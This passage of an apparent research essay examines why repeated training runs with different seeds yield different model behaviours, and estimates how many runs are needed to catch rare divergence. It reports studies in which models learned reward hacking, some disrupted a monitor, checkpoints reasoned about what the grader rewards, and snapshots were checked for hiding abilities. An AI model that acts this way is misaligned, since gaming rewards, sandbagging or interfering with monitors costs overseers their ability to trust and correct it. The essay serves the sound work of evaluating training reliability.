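The best-controlled support comes from the question-formation models. Every training question fitted both the structural rule and the word-order rule, so Zhao and colleagues could influence which rule a model learned only through the other sentences in the training data, some of which favoured one rule and some the other. Models were more likely to learn the structural rule when more of these sentences favoured it, but some still learned the word-order rule when all of them favoured the structural one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the sentences lacked variety. Increasing the number of layers from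 three to six made each model more consistent with itself but did not make the models agree with each other.

These models are tiny, though, and had never been trained on ordinary text, which is where a shared bias would come from. Their seeds also set all the starting weights, so the seeds resemble pretraining seeds more than fine-tuning seeds. The cognitive-bias experiment avoids these problems by using large pretrained models, and some biases still reversed direction between fine-tuning seeds.

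Reinforcement learning may leave similar choices open. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises experiments by Black and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute on open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. The training tasks allowed reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. The models learned to hack consistently, but broader misalignment, such as disrupting a monitor, appeared in only some models and runs.

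The open-choice explanation fits this contrast well. The reward directly favoured hacking, so the runs converged on it, but the reward did not determine how the models should treat a monitor. However, inconsistency across models and runs can come from different settings as well as different seeds.

The strongest counterexample again comes from question formation. T5 and its multilingual version mostly chose the structural rule even though the fine-tuning data left the choice open, so pretraining had largely determined it. Ambiguous fine-tuning data are therefore not enough to predict that seeds will differ, and a developer can't tell from those data alone which choices pretraining has left open.

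### Predictions for a frontier model

The explanations are compatible, because β/τ could grow quickly for one behaviour and stay near zero for another. But they make different predictions for a typical case.

| Behaviour | Shared bias | Moving peak | Open choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved diagnostic | Small spread, including on harder versions | Small spread, but larger on harder versions | Small spread, provided the data or pretraining settle the rule |
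| A newly acquired skill | Small spread, with all seeds improving together | Large spread, perhaps in two groups, which shrinks in later models | Small spread if training rewards the skill directly |
| A disposition that training leaves open | Small spread, even if the shared disposition is unwanted | Large spread only while the disposition is emerging | Large spread at any scale |

When models score near the maximum on a diagnostic, their scores vary little across seeds whichever explanation is right. A harder version of the same test would be more useful. If the seeds still agreed on it, that would favour a shared bias, while renewed disagreement would favour a moving peak.

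The most informative comparison for a newly acquired skill is between successive models. If only some copies of one model have the skill, while all copies of the next have it, the peak in variation has moved. The same pattern would be evidence against a shared bias, which should make copies improve together.

Training can leave open whether a model becomes reward-seeking, OpenAI's term for working out what the grader rewards and acting on that. During training, this can look the same as doing what the designers intended. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A shared bias predicts similar amounts of this reasoning across repeated training runs. An open choice allows the amounts to differ greatly between runs with equal rewards, in every generation of models. A moving peak predicts the largest differences in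 the first generation where the reasoning appears.

### Repeated runs in developers' publications

Testing these predictions requires repeating post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects what the model trains on, because the model learns from answers it samples itself. Two runs on the same prompts can produce different answers and earn different rewards, which leads to different training.

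*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) did repeat such training, with three independent runs of one recipe. It fitted each run's performance to the curve

r_C = r₀ + (A − r₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. Here C is the amount of computing, r₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B controls how efficiently computing turns into gains. The margin of error for A across runs was ±0.02.

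That is good evidence that the recipe reaches a similar level of skill each time, but not that the models behave alike out of distribution. In the same study, small-batch runs stopped improving on other benchmarks while their in-distribution performance kept rising. An average over many problems can also hide a new skill that only some runs acquired.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured dispositions across repeated runs of smaller models. It trained three models with five methods, eleven data mixtures and three seeds, and measured their agreement with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Each figure pools eleven groups of three runs, so it is far more reliable than an estimate from one group. If runs on different mixtures are independent, the sixfold difference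 probably reflects the model or the method rather than chance. The paper suggests that sampling during reinforcement learning is one source of the variation across seeds.

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), three copies of the model trained with different seeds to answer in a certain style also gave more stereotyped answers than the original, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The interval around the increase excluded zero for only one copy. The shared direction fits a common bias, but if each seed's direction were random, all three would still match a quarter of the time.

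Single runs are common in larger experiments. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that testing one model many times takes little compute compared with retraining it, so most of its results come from a single model. It repeated the final fine-tuning only for models based on Gemma 3 12B.

Conclusions about small effects are unreliable with so few runs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. Before reinforcement learning, one version was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another on a similar set in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. On one broad test of alignment, the version trained on examples of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on examples of good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make alignment more salient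 to the model. The difference could also be due to ordinary variation between runs, which a comparison with one run per condition can't rule out.

A later OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), has more internal checks. It replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. A version trained only on health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The error bars cover variation between test samples, not between training runs.

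A lucky or unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If the baseline were unusually bad, every other version would probably look better than it, but a control trained on the same conversations with a general reward for helpfulness did not. Versions trained on different sets of beneficial conversations all improved. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much a repeat of any one version would differ.

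Developers also test several snapshots of a model, which are easy to mistake for repeated runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check on whether models were hiding their abilities. The models tested included two partially trained snapshots from the same training run. Snapshots of one run show how behaviour changes during training, but they share most of their history, so they can't show what a different seed would have produced.

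### How many runs it takes to find a rare outcome

If 1% of runs diverge from the rest, the chance that five runs all look alike is 0.99⁵, or 95%. In general, if a share d of runs diverges, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d),

rounded up, which is about 3/d when d is small.

| Share of runs that diverge | Chance that five runs all look normal | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
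|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

If five runs look alike, that rules out only divergence rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Three runs rule out only rates above 63%. These figures assume that the test always detects a divergent copy. If it detects only half of them, a developer needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of detecting a divergence that occurs in 1% of runs.

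The cost is manageable for a small model. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune one copy of GPT-4o-mini, so 299 copies would cost about $5,200, excluding testing. A developer of a frontier model could limit the cost by repeating only the last and cheapest stage of training, but would then miss any divergence that arises in earlier stages.
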